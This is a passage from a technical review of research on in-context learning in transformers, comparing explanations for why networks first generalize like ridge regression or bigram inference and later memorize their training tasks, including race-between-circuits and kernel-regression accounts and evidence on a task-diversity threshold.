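Park and colleagues fitted the weights of the four predictors only on sequences from the training chains, then applied the same weights to new chains. In a network trained on 64 chains, the weight on bigram inference rose suddenly, and after about 1,000 steps it began to shift slowly to bigram retrieval. On new chains, the weighted mix of predictors reproduced both the sudden fall in the network's error and its later rise.

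The two-state example from the first section shows how the same weights can affect predictions on training chains and new chains so differently. After a long context from a training chain, both bigram predictors give the same switch probability, so their weights don't affect the network's prediction. On a new chain that switches half the time, bigram inference gives 0.5 and bigram retrieval gives 0.2. If the weight on retrieval rises from 0.1 to 0.7, the network's prediction falls from 0.47 to 0.29. Such a shift can therefore make predictions on new chains much worse while barely changing the training loss. In the actual ten-state task, the two predictors still differ somewhat on training chains at the context lengths used, so the fit can distinguish them.

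This is good evidence that networks lose generalization by shifting from bigram inference to bigram retrieval. But the weights do not explain the shift, because Park and colleagues refitted them at each stage. They propose that the algorithms compete throughout training and that retrieval slowly wins because it predicts the training chains better.

Park and colleagues support the idea of a race with experiments that make memorizing easier. In networks four times as wide, bigram inference appeared only with 16 times as many chains. A wider network can surely still perform bigram inference, so they conclude that it learns the retrieval methods relatively sooner. However, they kept total computation constant, so the wider networks also trained for fewer steps. With chains of two states instead of ten, bigram inference almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. A two-state chain has only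 two free probabilities to store, compared with 90 for a ten-state chain. But 2,048 chains also cover the two-state possibilities densely, so retrieval and inference would give similar predictions and be hard to tell apart.

### How an induction head gets started

A race can explain the threshold only if the speeds of the two methods depend differently on M. Memorizing takes longer with a longer list, but bigram inference appears at about the same step for every M large enough to produce it. Gibson and colleagues explain the timing of bigram inference with a theory of how the induction head forms.

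They analysed a simplified two-layer network with attention but no MLPs, trained on a new chain in every sequence. Its prediction is a weighted average of four guesses. One repeats the current state. The other three are averages over the context, taken by the first layer, by the second layer, or by both in turn. The ten states are interchangeable on average, which reduces the network to a handful of numbers, and only two of those that control attention grow during training. If A_ij is the attention that position i pays to position j, then

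$$A^{(1)}_{ij}\propto e^{\delta\,\mathbf 1[j=i-1]},\qquad A^{(2)}_{ij}\propto \exp\Big(\beta\sum_{k\le j}A^{(1)}_{jk}\,\mathbf 1[x_k=x_i]\Big).$$

The number δ sets how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and β sets how strongly the second layer favours positions where the first layer's output contains the current state. When both are large, the two layers form an induction head and carry out bigram inference.

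At the start of training, δ and β are zero and both layers attend equally to every position, so the three averages all equal the state frequencies. Training soon removes the guess that repeats the current state, because it is harmful on average, and the network then performs unigram inference.

The network stays at the plateau for a long time because δ and β are useful mainly in combination. In a rough calculation, only their product affects the loss. If so, the loss surface would be flat at the plateau, and nothing would push δ and β toward positive rather than negative values.

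A more careful calculation reveals a slight slope in each direction:

$$L\approx L_{\text{unigram}}-c_\delta\,\delta-c_\beta\,\beta .$$

The slope in δ comes from a small tendency of random chains to return. Averaged over its states, a chain from the flat Dirichlet distribution with ten states is back where it was two steps earlier about 10.8% of the time, instead of 10%. The state just before the current one is therefore slightly more likely than the others to come next, and the first layer gains a little by giving it extra weight. For C states,

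$$c_\delta\approx\frac{w_B}{N}\cdot\frac{C-1}{C^2+C},$$

where w_B is the weight on the first layer's average. The second factor is about 0.08 for ten states.

The slope in β comes from pairs of states that often occur together. Suppose that B usually follows A. Most occurrences of B then have an A just before them, so a plain average of the sequence up to that point contains slightly more A than usual. When the current state is A, attending to positions whose averages are rich in A leads to B a little more often, and B is indeed the likely next state. The extra A makes up a share of about 1/i of the average at position i. Adding these shares over the sequence gives 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, or roughly log N, so that

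$$c_\beta\approx\frac{w_C\,\kappa\,\log N}{N}.$$

Here w_C is the weight on the second layer's average. Gibson and colleagues prove that the quantity inside the average κ is nonnegative for every transition matrix.

Both numbers therefore rise slowly and steadily during the plateau. Once they are near 1, the exponentials in the attention formula make each further increase lower the loss much more, so the loss drops suddenly. The slope in δ helps build the induction head even though it comes from the first layer's average, which the finished circuit doesn't use.

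Edelman and colleagues explained the order of the unigram and bigram stages with a simplified network that spent little time at the unigram stage. The two weak slopes add an explanation for the length of the plateau and suggest why that length does not depend on M. Both slopes are averages over random chains, and a list of a hundred chains should have nearly the same averages as the whole distribution.

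### Testing the formation theory

Because β grows faster than δ, it sets the pace, and the time until the drop should scale as

$$\tau\sim\frac{N}{\log N}.$$

Lengthening the sequence from 256 to 1,024 states should then make the plateau about 3.2 times as long, not four times. Gibson and colleagues confirmed this scaling in the simplified network and in a more standard two-layer transformer. They trained both with ordinary stochastic gradient descent to predict only the state after a sequence of fixed length. Training normally includes predictions at every position, and the shorter contexts give a stronger training signal. The theory predicts that the plateau's length then grows as N/(log N)², and the more standard network roughly matched this prediction.

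In a second test, Gibson and colleagues removed δ's own slope by redrawing the second-to-last state of each sequence at random, which destroys the tendency to return but leaves longer-range patterns intact. With that slope gone, δ should grow only through its connection with β, in proportion to the square of the training time. It did so in the simplified network, while β still grew in proportion to time.

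The scaling law did not hold for the optimizer and position encoding used in the main Markov chain experiments. The AdamW optimizer divides each gradient by a running measure of its size, so a small gradient no longer means slow progress. With AdamW and predictions at every position, the time to the drop was nearly constant as N changed. The predicted scaling also failed with rotary position embeddings, which encode position by rotating the same vectors that carry the content, leaving no separate number for δ. When the starting weights were very small, neither δ nor β followed the simple growth laws.

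The theory gives a plausible reason why networks move toward an induction head. It predicts the timing in networks close to its assumptions but not in the main experiments, where the claim that formation time is independent of M is based on direct observation.

### How a small lead grows

Gibson and colleagues describe the contest between two circuits, a and b, with a simple formula. Let p_a and p_b be the probabilities that the circuits give to the actual next state. The network's probability is

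$$\hat p=\vartheta\,p_a+(1-\vartheta)\,p_b,$$

where the gate ϑ, between 0 and 1, is the share that circuit a has in the prediction. The loss is −log p̂, and differentiating it gives

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial\vartheta}=\frac{p_a-p_b}{\hat p},\qquad
-\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_a}=\frac{\vartheta}{\hat p}\,\frac{\partial p_a}{\partial\theta_a},\qquad
-\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_b}=\frac{1-\vartheta}{\hat p}\,\frac{\partial p_b}{\partial\theta_b},$$

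where θ_a and θ_b are the weights of the two circuits.

The gate shifts toward whichever circuit currently predicts better. Each circuit's gradient is proportional to its share, so as the leading circuit gains share, the other's gradient shrinks. Suppose circuit a assigns probability 0.6 to the next state and circuit b assigns it 0.3. With equal shares, the factor in front of b's gradient is 0.5/0.45, or about 1.1. If a's share rises to 0.9, the factor falls to 0.1/0.57, or about 0.18. Circuit b then learns at roughly a sixth of its earlier speed, even if it would have become the better predictor.

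In the Markov chain task, unigram retrieval and bigram inference compete first. With few chains, unigram retrieval develops quickly and leaves little gradient for the induction head. With many chains, it develops slowly enough for the induction head to form. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, which adds scores instead of mixing probabilities, the circuit that first explains the data also slows the other.

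### Moving the threshold

To locate the threshold, Gibson and colleagues measured the share of the second layer's attention that went to positions just after earlier occurrences of the current state. They counted a network as having an induction head if this share exceeded 0.45 at any time in the first 10,000 steps. By this test, the threshold was near 94 chains. Networks rarely formed an induction head just below the threshold and usually did just above it, with few intermediate cases.

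Of 64 networks trained at M = 94 with different random seeds, some formed an induction head early, and others had not formed one after 50,000 steps. A race between circuits that ends suddenly would produce this all-or-nothing pattern. The pattern alone does not rule out the trade-off view, because a Bayesian learner that gives the two solutions nearly even odds could also end up at either one.

Two interventions provide a more direct test. In the first, Gibson and colleagues slowed the induction head by cutting the gradient through the first layer's attention to the previous state to a tenth. They trained the networks ten times as long to allow for the slower learning, and the threshold roughly doubled.

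This result is hard to explain by accuracy and complexity alone. The intervention changes how fast some weights move but not what the network computes with any given weights. Every solution keeps the same loss, local learning coefficient and compressed size, so a formula that uses only those quantities would predict no change in the threshold. The change must come from the path that training takes.

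The second intervention gave the second layer's MLP a learned vector that identified the chain behind each sequence. The network no longer had to work out the chain from the context, so it could memorize faster, and the threshold rose about tenfold. This effect is larger than the first intervention's, but it is less decisive evidence that circuits compete on speed. Knowing the chain also makes memorizing simpler and more accurate, since the network can use the right transition matrix from the first state onward. The trade-off view would therefore also predict a higher threshold.

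Gibson and colleagues checked that each intervention mainly affected its intended circuit. Slowing the induction head did not delay memorization in networks trained on few chains, and supplying the chain's identity did not change when the induction head formed in networks trained on many.

### Why a slower circuit can still take over

With somewhat more than 94 chains, the induction head forms first, but the network later switches to bigram retrieval. Speed cannot explain this switch, because if all that mattered was which circuit formed first, the network would keep using the induction head.

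Gibson and colleagues, like Park and colleagues, attribute the model's later switch to the fact that bigram retrieval has a lower training loss. Under the gate formula, a circuit that has fallen behind still has a small gradient, so it keeps improving and can eventually win. Once it predicts the training chains better than the induction head does, the gate starts to shift toward it, and it learns faster. The weak gradient may also explain why generalization appears suddenly but fades slowly.

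The race therefore requires the same difference in loss that drives the later switch in the trade-off view. The two views disagree mainly about why the general method comes first. Carroll and colleagues and Wurgaft and colleagues attribute this to its simplicity, whereas the race view attributes it to how fast the method forms. The simpler method is often also the faster one to form, because gradient descent may find simple circuits quickly. Slowing the induction head tests the effect of speed separately from that of simplicity, and the result shows that speed matters at the lower threshold. The experiment does not test whether complexity also delays the later switch from bigram inference to bigram retrieval.

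Gibson and colleagues propose an upper threshold on list length, set by the network's capacity, above which bigram inference lasts. The loss difference alone would not predict this threshold. If memorizing always has the lower loss and its gradient never quite disappears, every network should eventually switch to memorizing, however long the list. A later section examines the evidence for the threshold.

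The evidence for a race is weaker in regression. Networks come closest to ridge regression later in training when the list is longer. A race would produce this delay if longer lists slow memorizing, but the trade-off view predicts it too. The experiments that changed the speed of a single circuit all concern induction heads in the Markov chain task. In the one-layer network where Wurgaft and colleagues found transience, any race would have to be between other circuits, so the theory of how induction heads form would not explain its timing.

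## The view that generalizing is an early stage of memorizing

Turnbull and Simon argue that one method is enough in the regression task, whereas the trade-off and race views assume that a network has two and moves from one to the other. A model trained on a fixed list of tasks approximates dMMSE throughout training, and its early, rough approximation is close to ridge. On this view, a model that generalizes is underfitting. It has learned the simple part of dMMSE but not the details that tie dMMSE to the training list. Further training adds those details, which lower the training loss and make predictions on new tasks worse.

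If this view is right, it solves both puzzles from the first section, because the process that produces ridge also removes it. Turnbull and Simon derive the argument from kernel regression, which is simple enough that they can calculate what it has learned at each stage.

### Kernel regression

*Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) describes kernel regression as two steps. A fixed function turns each input into a long list of numbers called features, such as products of the input's entries. A linear fit then finds a weight for each feature. Training changes only these weights, whereas an ordinary neural network also adjusts its features, a process called feature learning.

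The features can be too numerous to write out, so the method works with a kernel K(z, z′), which gives the dot product of the features of two inputs. The prediction for a new input z is

$$\hat f(z)=k(z)^\top(K+\delta I)^{-1}\mathbf y ,$$

where k(z) holds the kernel between z and each of the n training inputs, the matrix K holds the kernel between every pair of training inputs, **y** holds their outputs, and δ is a small penalty. This formula resembles ridge, but the two work on different data. Kernel regression fits its weights to the whole training set, while ridge fits a vector to the examples in one context.

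Very wide neural networks with suitable starting weights train like kernel regression, so theorists often use it as a simplified model of them. Turnbull and Simon apply it to in-context regression by joining each sequence into a single vector,

$$z=(x_1,y_1,\dots,x_L,y_L,x_{L+1}),$$

where L is the number of examples. The target is y for the last input. With seven examples in five dimensions, z has 47 entries. The model has no attention. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, had already found that MLPs without attention learn such tasks about as well as transformers for the same amount of computation. Kernel regression goes further and gives up feature learning as well.

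### Which components come first

The features of a kernel vary a lot in some directions and little in others. Each main direction of variation defines a function of the input, called an eigenfunction, and the amount of variation along it is the eigenvalue λ. (This λ has nothing to do with the local learning coefficient.) Any target can be written as a weighted sum of eigenfunctions. After n training inputs, kernel regression has on average learned a fraction

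$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\zeta}$$

of the i-th component, where ζ is a number that falls as n grows. When ζ is 0.1, for example, the model has learned 91% of a component with eigenvalue 1 but only 9% of one with eigenvalue 0.01. Components with larger eigenvalues therefore come first, a tendency called spectral bias.

For the kernels in this analysis, a larger eigenvalue usually means a polynomial of lower degree. Karkada and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian kernel of width h and a single number x as input. If h is much larger than the spread of the data, the features are approximately

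$$1,\quad \frac{x}{h},\quad \frac{x^2}{\sqrt2\,h^2},\quad\dots$$

and each one varies far less than the one before. The model first fits a constant, then a straight line, then a parabola.

With unlimited data, kernel regression converges to the mean of y given z. On the training tasks that mean is dMMSE, so the model learns dMMSE one degree at a time. Only odd degrees matter, because the dMMSE prediction is ŵ·x_{L+1} and ŵ depends on the examples only through Σxxᵀ and Σyx. Both sums have degree two, so ŵ has only even-degree terms, and multiplying by x_{L+1} raises each degree by one.

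### The three stages

At degree 1, the model cannot use the examples. Its estimate of w is the mean of the training vectors, w̄, whatever the context.

At degree 3, the model adds a term that sums y times x over the context. For inputs with unit variance, the estimate is approximately

$$\hat w_3=\bar w+\frac{1}{L+d+1}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{L}y_jx_j-L\bar w\Big).$$

The sum carries information about w because inputs that point in the same direction as w have large positive outputs. Each product y_j x_j equals w on average, so the sum of the L products equals Lw on average. This holds for any w, including vectors that are not on the list.

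From degree 5 onward, the model adds products of such sums, and the average estimate is no longer a linear function of the true task. It bends toward the training vectors by an amount that depends on how they are arranged.

The factor in the degree-3 formula comes from a short calculation. Write s for the sum Σyx and leave out the noise. For normal inputs,

$$\mathbb E[s]=Lw,\qquad \mathbb E\lVert s\rVert^2=L(L+d+1)\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

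The multiple of s that comes closest to w in squared error is E[s·w] / E‖s‖², which is 1/(L + d + 1). On average, the estimate is therefore

$$\frac{L}{L+d+1}\,w .$$

With 16 examples in eight dimensions, the factor is 16/25, or 0.64. It approaches 1 only when the examples greatly outnumber the dimensions.

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett derived this factor differently in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023). They studied a single layer of linear attention (attention without the usual softmax step) trained on a new task in every sequence. They proved that gradient descent with infinitely small steps, from suitable starting weights, converges to the degree-3 formula with w̄ = 0. Turnbull and Simon note that such networks cannot represent dMMSE, so their training has no later stage.

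### Why ridge and dMMSE agree at first

The remaining step is to show that the early terms of dMMSE are also terms of ridge. Turnbull and Simon do this with cumulants, a series of numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first is the mean and the second is the variance. The third measures lopsidedness, and the fourth measures how much heavier or lighter the tails are than those of a normal distribution with the same variance. Each cumulant leaves out whatever the earlier ones already imply. For a single variable w, they are the coefficients in

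$$\log\mathbb E\big[e^{tw}\big]=\kappa_1t+\frac{\kappa_2}{2}t^2+\frac{\kappa_3}{6}t^3+\dots$$

For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v, the left side is exactly μt + vt²/2, so all cumulants beyond the second are zero.

Turnbull and Simon proved that each cumulant of the training list first enters dMMSE in full at a particular degree:

| Degree | Cumulant of the training list |
|---|---|
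| 1 | mean |
| 3 | covariance |
| 5 | third |
| 7 | fourth |

The terms of ridge come from the same calculation, with the normal distribution in place of the list. The two predictors therefore have nearly the same terms up to degree 3, as long as the list's mean and covariance are close to those of the normal distribution. Only dMMSE has the later terms that carry third and higher cumulants. (The match at degree 3 is not perfect, because part of the third cumulant can already enter there if the list is lopsided.)

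The one-dimensional example from the first section shows this in numbers. Its training list holds w = +1 and w = −1, whose first four cumulants are 0, 1, 0 and −2. A standard normal distribution has 0, 1, 0 and 0, so the two first differ at the fourth. For this list, the dMMSE formula simplifies to

$$\hat w_{\text{dMMSE}}=\tanh\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_j x_jy_j\Big),$$

an S-shaped curve that levels off at the two stored tasks. The degree-3 part is the straight line that best fits this curve over the training data. With noise included, its slope is 1/(L + d + 1 + σ²). After ten examples, each with x = 1 and no noise in y, the estimates are:

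| Predictor | New task (0.4) | Stored task (1) |
|---|---|---|
| dMMSE up to degree 3 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Ridge | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Full dMMSE | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Truncated dMMSE does much better than full dMMSE on the new task, even though both use a list of only two tasks.

Using a best-fit line matters because the first term of the power series for tanh, which is also a straight line, would give an estimate of 16 for the new task. Turnbull and Simon warn that cutting off a power series this way gives the wrong coefficients for both dMMSE and ridge.

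They also proved that replacing the training list in the dMMSE formula with a normal distribution of the same mean and covariance gives exactly ridge with that mean and covariance. Equivalently, dMMSE becomes ridge when every cumulant beyond the second is set to zero.

A list of M tasks drawn at random from a normal distribution has small nonzero higher cumulants by chance, and these shrink roughly as 1/√M. Going from 64 tasks to 4,096 makes them about eight times smaller. The terms that produce memorization are then weaker, and leaving them out raises the training loss less.

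### Transience in models with fixed features

Turnbull and Simon tested the stages with a kernel trained on 16 tasks in five dimensions, with seven examples per sequence. An ordinary kernel has to fit roughly L²d²/2 useless degree-2 functions, about 600 even at this small size, before it learns the degree-3 term. To avoid this, they built a kernel that contains only odd degrees and is linear in the last input.

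As the number of training sequences grew, the error on training tasks fell steadily, and the error on new tasks fell toward that of ridge regression as the model learned the degree-3 term. The measurements agree with the theory up to 50,000 sequences, where they stop. The error on new tasks rises only after that point, on a theoretical curve that extends to 10¹² sequences. The experiment therefore supports the first two stages but does not show the third.

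Turnbull and Simon also adjusted the inputs so that Σxxᵀ was the same multiple of the identity matrix in every sequence. With this adjustment, ridge is a multiple of Σyx, so its degree is exactly 3. The experiment therefore tests the order of the stages better than it tests whether degree 3 is close to ridge on ordinary inputs.

To reach the third stage, they used random-feature networks, which have two layers but train only the second, leaving the first at its random starting weights. With enough random features, such a network behaves like kernel regression, and it can train on far more data. In a version that solved for the second layer exactly, the error on new tasks fell below dMMSE's after about 4,000 sequences but stayed well above ridge's.

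The clearest result came from a random-feature network with 8,192 features, trained by gradient descent on about 3.4 billion sequences. Each sequence had five examples and came from one of eight tasks in four dimensions. Turnbull and Simon measured how much of each term of dMMSE the network had learned, along with its error on new tasks. This error dropped below dMMSE's between about 100,000 and a million sequences, as the network learned the degree-3 term. This error was lowest once the network had fully learned that term. After about ten million sequences, the network began to learn a degree-5 term and the error rose back toward dMMSE's.

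This model shows transience even though it cannot learn features or build an induction head. Its squared error is a convex function of the second layer's weights, so it has no separate minima. The training loss keeps falling as the network passes through predictions close to ridge. The free energy formula that Carroll and colleagues used treats ridge as a separate minimum, but this model has no minimum there.

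Transience therefore does not require distinct circuits, a race between them or separate minima, so the rise and fall of generalization is no longer evidence on its own for two competing mechanisms. The result does not rule out any of these in transformers, and Gibson and colleagues have traced separate circuits in networks trained on Markov chains.

In one run, a random-feature network generalized from only four tasks with carefully chosen statistics. When Turnbull and Simon reduced the fourth cumulant of the training list, transformers memorized it later. The theory also implies that a model with enough data and capacity will eventually memorize any finite list.

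### Do networks that learn features follow the same order?

Several experiments outside in-context learning suggest that a kernel's eigenvalues still predict the order of learning when a network learns features. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer MLPs, each on a single polynomial, and the eigenvalues predicted the order in which the polynomials became learnable. Feature learning did shorten the delays. Training time grew roughly as 1/√λ, where λ is the eigenvalue, so a polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller took about ten times as long to learn, whereas gradient descent on fixed features would take about 100 times as long.

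*Sliding down the stairs* (2024) reports a similar order for input statistics. Two-layer networks learned to separate two classes first by their means, then by their covariances and finally by their higher cumulants, with long plateaus in between. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) offers a reason, based on expanding the loss in moments of the input. At the start of training, the contributions of the terms shrink very quickly as their order increases, so low-order terms dominate. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) applies spectral bias to diffusion models, where the same puzzle arises.

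These findings make it plausible that a transformer also learns the simple part of dMMSE first. The evidence is indirect, because the two studies of classes and moments concern the shape of the input data, while the argument about transience is about the shape of the task list.

### Short contexts

For the contexts used in most experiments, the degree-3 formula is much less accurate than ridge. With 16 examples in eight dimensions and noise variance 0.25, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true w is about 2.9 for the degree-3 formula and less than 0.3 for ridge. Estimating zero every time gives 8.

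Transformers do much better than the degree-3 formula. Panwar and colleagues trained a network on 256 tasks, and at the point in training when its error on new tasks was lowest, it matched ridge at every context length. It must have learned terms beyond degree 3 that help on new tasks, but not yet those that hurt.

Turnbull and Simon identify one such term. It has degree 5, appears in both ridge and dMMSE, and corrects for the uneven spread of the inputs in a short context. On average it adds a further fraction

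$$\frac{L(d+1)}{(L+d+1)(L+d+3)}$$

of the true task, or 0.21 in this example, which brings the total from 0.64 to 0.85. A kernel would tend to learn this term too late, because the degree-5 terms that memorize the list usually have larger eigenvalues. Turnbull and Simon conjecture that networks with feature learning often pick it up earlier when the list is not very lopsided, but they have not proved this.

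The argument is stronger for cumulants than for degrees. Removing the higher cumulants from dMMSE gives ridge for any context length, apart from small differences in the mean and covariance, whereas removing the higher degrees gives ridge only when contexts are long. The eigenvalue calculation explains why a model would learn low degrees first, but to match ridge in a short context, a model must learn some high-degree terms early and others later.

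### The cost of fixed features

Kernels also need far more data than transformers to memorize. The number of possible terms explains much of this. An input with 47 entries has 1,128 different products of two entries but 230,300 products of four, and an ordinary kernel has to learn the lower-degree functions before the useful higher-degree ones. For a random-feature network with 15 examples in eight dimensions, Turnbull and Simon estimated that the degree-5 terms would take at least 100 times as much data as the degree-3 term.

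The transformer that Carroll and colleagues trained on 16 tasks in eight dimensions started to move away from ridge after about 2.7 million sequences. The random-feature network needed about ten million to do the same on an easier problem, with eight tasks in four dimensions. The comparison is not exact, since the transformer learned from a prediction at every position and the random-feature network from only one per sequence.

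*Learning from higher-order statistics, efficiently* (2023) points to the same gap in a different task, where random features needed much more data than trained networks to learn from the fourth and higher cumulants of their inputs. The theory may therefore identify which statistics a transformer uses to memorize without predicting how long memorizing takes.

However, fixed features are not always worse for memorizing. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compared two models, each with one layer of linear attention, on tasks where y is a nonlinear function of w·x. One applied fixed nonlinear features before attention, and the other applied a learned nonlinear function after it. The model with the learned function typically needed fewer training sequences, but the model with fixed features could reach a lower error on the training tasks when there were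 few of them and plenty of data.

Their calculations also show that, for nonlinear tasks, the fixed-feature model needs a context whose length grows as d^k to recover the degree-k part of the target. The other model needs only a length proportional to d to recover all degrees at once. An account based on fixed features could therefore be wrong about what a transformer can learn from a context of ordinary length.

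### Approximations and other tasks

To calculate the eigenvalues, Turnbull and Simon approximate each kernel with a power series in z·z′ and assume that its coefficients fall quickly. They give a proof sketch for this method but no general proof. The method agreed well with numerical checks on four kernels, with lists of 1 to 256 tasks. The formula for the error at each n also approximates the eigenfunctions as independent normal variables. It fails for regression in one dimension, though Turnbull and Simon saw no such failure in higher dimensions.

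Karkada and colleagues found that, for images and other data, a closely related approximation became inaccurate when the kernel was too narrow, when the data were far from normally distributed or, for some kernels, when the data had few effective dimensions. The in-context analysis covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs. Turnbull and Simon expect the general method to be contained in the simple part of the memorizing one for other tasks too, but do not try to show it.

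Nobody has extended the argument to Markov chains, and parts of it would have to change. The rows of the transition matrices come from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which has nonzero cumulants beyond the second. Bigram inference depends on that whole distribution, so removing the higher cumulants from bigram retrieval would not produce bigram inference. In regression, a long context brings Σxxᵀ close to a fixed multiple of the identity matrix, which reduces ridge to a simple sum. Bigram inference would not simplify in the same way, because it divides by the number of visits to the current state, which differs from chain to chain even in a very long context.

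The order of learning in Markov chains fits the general idea, since networks learn to use state frequencies before they learn to use transitions. But bigram inference appears suddenly, seemingly because it relies on two attention layers that are useful only together. A model that trains a single layer on fixed features has no such dependence between layers.

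## Whether generalization lasts above the task-diversity threshold

Networks trained on long lists of tasks still resemble ridge or bigram inference when training stops. If more training would not change this, the task-diversity threshold is a real boundary. If more training would lead them to memorize the list, the threshold is only the length of the longest list a network can memorize in one run, and it should rise with longer runs.

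All three explanations of transience suggest that the network eventually memorizes. In the free energy formula, dMMSE's advantage in loss eventually outweighs its complexity for every finite M. The weighted-average model of Wurgaft and colleagues gives the same result whenever memorizing has the lower loss. Turnbull and Simon call generalization "a milestone on the road to memorization". But all three explanations depend on the assumption that the network can represent a memorizing solution and that training can reach it.

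### Extending the runs

Raventós and colleagues tested whether their threshold came from too little training. They lengthened the runs of their small network, which has four layers and vectors of 64 numbers, from 500,000 to two million steps. At 512 sequences per step, the longer runs used about a billion sequences, or 250,000 per task with 4,096 tasks. The threshold stayed between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

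Well below the threshold, the distance to ridge fell to a minimum and then rose, while above the threshold it fell until the end of training. As a control, Raventós and colleagues also trained a network on a new task in every sequence, so it had no fixed set of tasks to memorize. The networks above the threshold followed nearly the same curve as the control and finished about equally close to ridge. Had these networks begun to memorize, their distance to ridge should have diverged from the control's.

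The timing of the minimum gives further evidence. Up to 2¹⁰ tasks, the step t\* at which a network came closest to ridge followed

$$t^*\propto M^{0.47},$$

so doubling the list delayed the closest approach by about 39%. With longer lists, the networks never reached a turning point, although the law put it within the two million steps.

The law predicts that a run four times as long is enough for a list about 19 times as long, because 4 raised to the power 1/0.47 is about 19. The threshold should therefore have risen far above 2¹², but it stayed within its interval. Raventós and colleagues conclude that networks on either side of the threshold learn differently, and that underfitting alone does not explain the result.

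A break in the law is weaker evidence for a permanent boundary, because the turning point could start to come much later as M grows. Suppose that above 2¹⁰ tasks the time to the turning point grew as M³, an exponent invented for illustration. Training four times as long would then raise the largest M at which the turning point appears by a factor of only 1.6. Raventós and colleagues located the threshold to within a factor of two, so they could have missed a shift of this size. Their runs are much stronger evidence against a continuation of the 0.47 law than against late memorization.

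### Slow drift toward memorizing

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that a network above the threshold only gets closer to ridge. They trained networks on 256 and 512 regression tasks for 100,000 steps, and these networks generalized throughout. During training, the networks moved closer to both ideal predictors, ridge and dMMSE, but they approached dMMSE faster, so their score, which is 0 for ridge and 1 for dMMSE, kept rising. In the urn task, the score also rose slowly, even with long lists.

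A network can approach both ridge and dMMSE at once by reducing errors unrelated to either. If each set of predictions is a point, with ridge and dMMSE one unit apart, a network's position depends on how far it has moved along the line from ridge to dMMSE and how far these errors put it off the line. The table uses invented numbers.

| | Position along the line | Distance off the line | Distance to ridge | Distance to dMMSE | Score |
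|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| Later, after moving toward dMMSE | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Later, with no such move | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.13 |

In the last row, only the network's unrelated error decreases, and its score falls. With ordinary Euclidean distances, if a network nearer to ridge is losing unrelated error, its score can rise only if it also moves along the line toward dMMSE. The drift that Wurgaft and colleagues measured is therefore probably real movement toward memorizing.

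They call the result a refutation of Raventós and colleagues, which is too strong. The distance to ridge, which Raventós and colleagues had plotted, was still falling in these networks. Also, 256 and 512 tasks are far fewer than the 2¹¹ to 2¹² at which the small network crossed its threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues treat a network as past the threshold if it still generalizes after 100,000 steps, so these networks could be ordinary transient cases that needed more training before the distance began to rise. Wurgaft and colleagues themselves think the distance to ridge would probably start to rise eventually for every list length they examined, though perhaps only after very long training.

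They also measured when networks switched, using the urn task with eight types of ball and sequences of 128 draws. They counted a network as having switched when its score reached one half. The switching time grew faster than linearly with M, as their formula predicts from the gaps in loss and complexity. The last two switches did not match the prediction, which they attribute to slower progress toward memorizing late in training.

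The formula gives a finite switching time whenever memorizing has the lower loss, but that time can grow without limit as the gap in loss closes. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that generalization would then persist however long training lasted. But the gap closes because the list has become so long that both predictors give similar outputs, so the memorizing predictor handles new tasks well too. This cannot be what happens at the threshold in regression, where Raventós and colleagues found that dMMSE was still much worse than ridge on new tasks, while their networks matched ridge.

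### A proposed upper threshold for Markov chains

Gibson and colleagues argue that the Markov chain task has a second threshold, M₂, far above the one near 94 chains. Between the two thresholds, bigram retrieval eventually replaces bigram inference, while above M₂ bigram inference lasts indefinitely. They acknowledge that M₂ is hard to observe, because the training loss keeps falling slowly and a network that has not memorized by the end of a run might do so later.

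They therefore estimated M₂ from shorter lists. For each list, they measured the time between the sudden appearance of bigram inference and the moment when the training loss first fell below that of bigram inference. They treat the second event as a sign of memorization because a network cannot reach such a loss without using its list. This waiting time grew roughly as

$$\Delta\tau\propto (M_2-M)^{-2},$$

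with M₂ near 7,000 chains. The formula implies very long waits close to M₂:

| Number of chains | Waiting time, relative to 1,000 chains |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 2.25 |
| 5,000 | 9 |
| 6,000 | 36 |
| 6,900 | 3,600 |

These ratios leave out an offset that Gibson and colleagues included in their fit.

In the formula, the waiting time becomes infinite at M₂, so fitting it to any steeply growing set of times can produce a value for M₂. Exponential growth would also steepen as M increases, but the waiting time would stay finite for every M. It is hard to tell which kind of growth is occurring without measurements close to the supposed threshold, where the runs become impractically long.

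The second estimate comes from counting memorized chains. For each training chain m, Gibson and colleagues computed

$$\Delta_m=\big\langle L_{\text{network}}-L_{\text{bigram inference}}\big\rangle_{\text{sequences from chain }m},$$

which is negative if the network predicts that chain better than bigram inference does. A network can do slightly better on some chains by luck. To allow for this, they trained three networks for a million steps with a new chain in every sequence and tested them on 10,000 fixed chains. The scores typically varied by about 0.001, so Gibson and colleagues counted a chain as memorized only if its score was below −0.001.

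The share of memorized chains rose along an S-shaped curve during training. A curve fitted for each list length gave the level at which the share would flatten. For lists longer than about 256 chains, this final share fell as the list grew, which suggests that the network could memorize only part of the list. A straight line through the decline reaches zero near 5,000 chains. Counting every chain with a negative score as memorized changed the slope of the decline but not the overall pattern.

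This estimate involves two extrapolations, first to the end of training and then to longer lists. The estimate from waiting times involves only the extrapolation to longer lists. The two results, 5,000 and 7,000, are reasonably close, but both come from networks that were still memorizing at least some chains. If memorization has a slow late phase that these runs were too short to show, both estimates would be too low.

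Partial memorization also means that a network can use different methods for different tasks. It could beat bigram inference on some stored chains and do no better than bigram inference on the rest. The waiting time ends when memorization first lowers the average loss below that of bigram inference. This can happen long before the network learns the whole list, or even if it never does.

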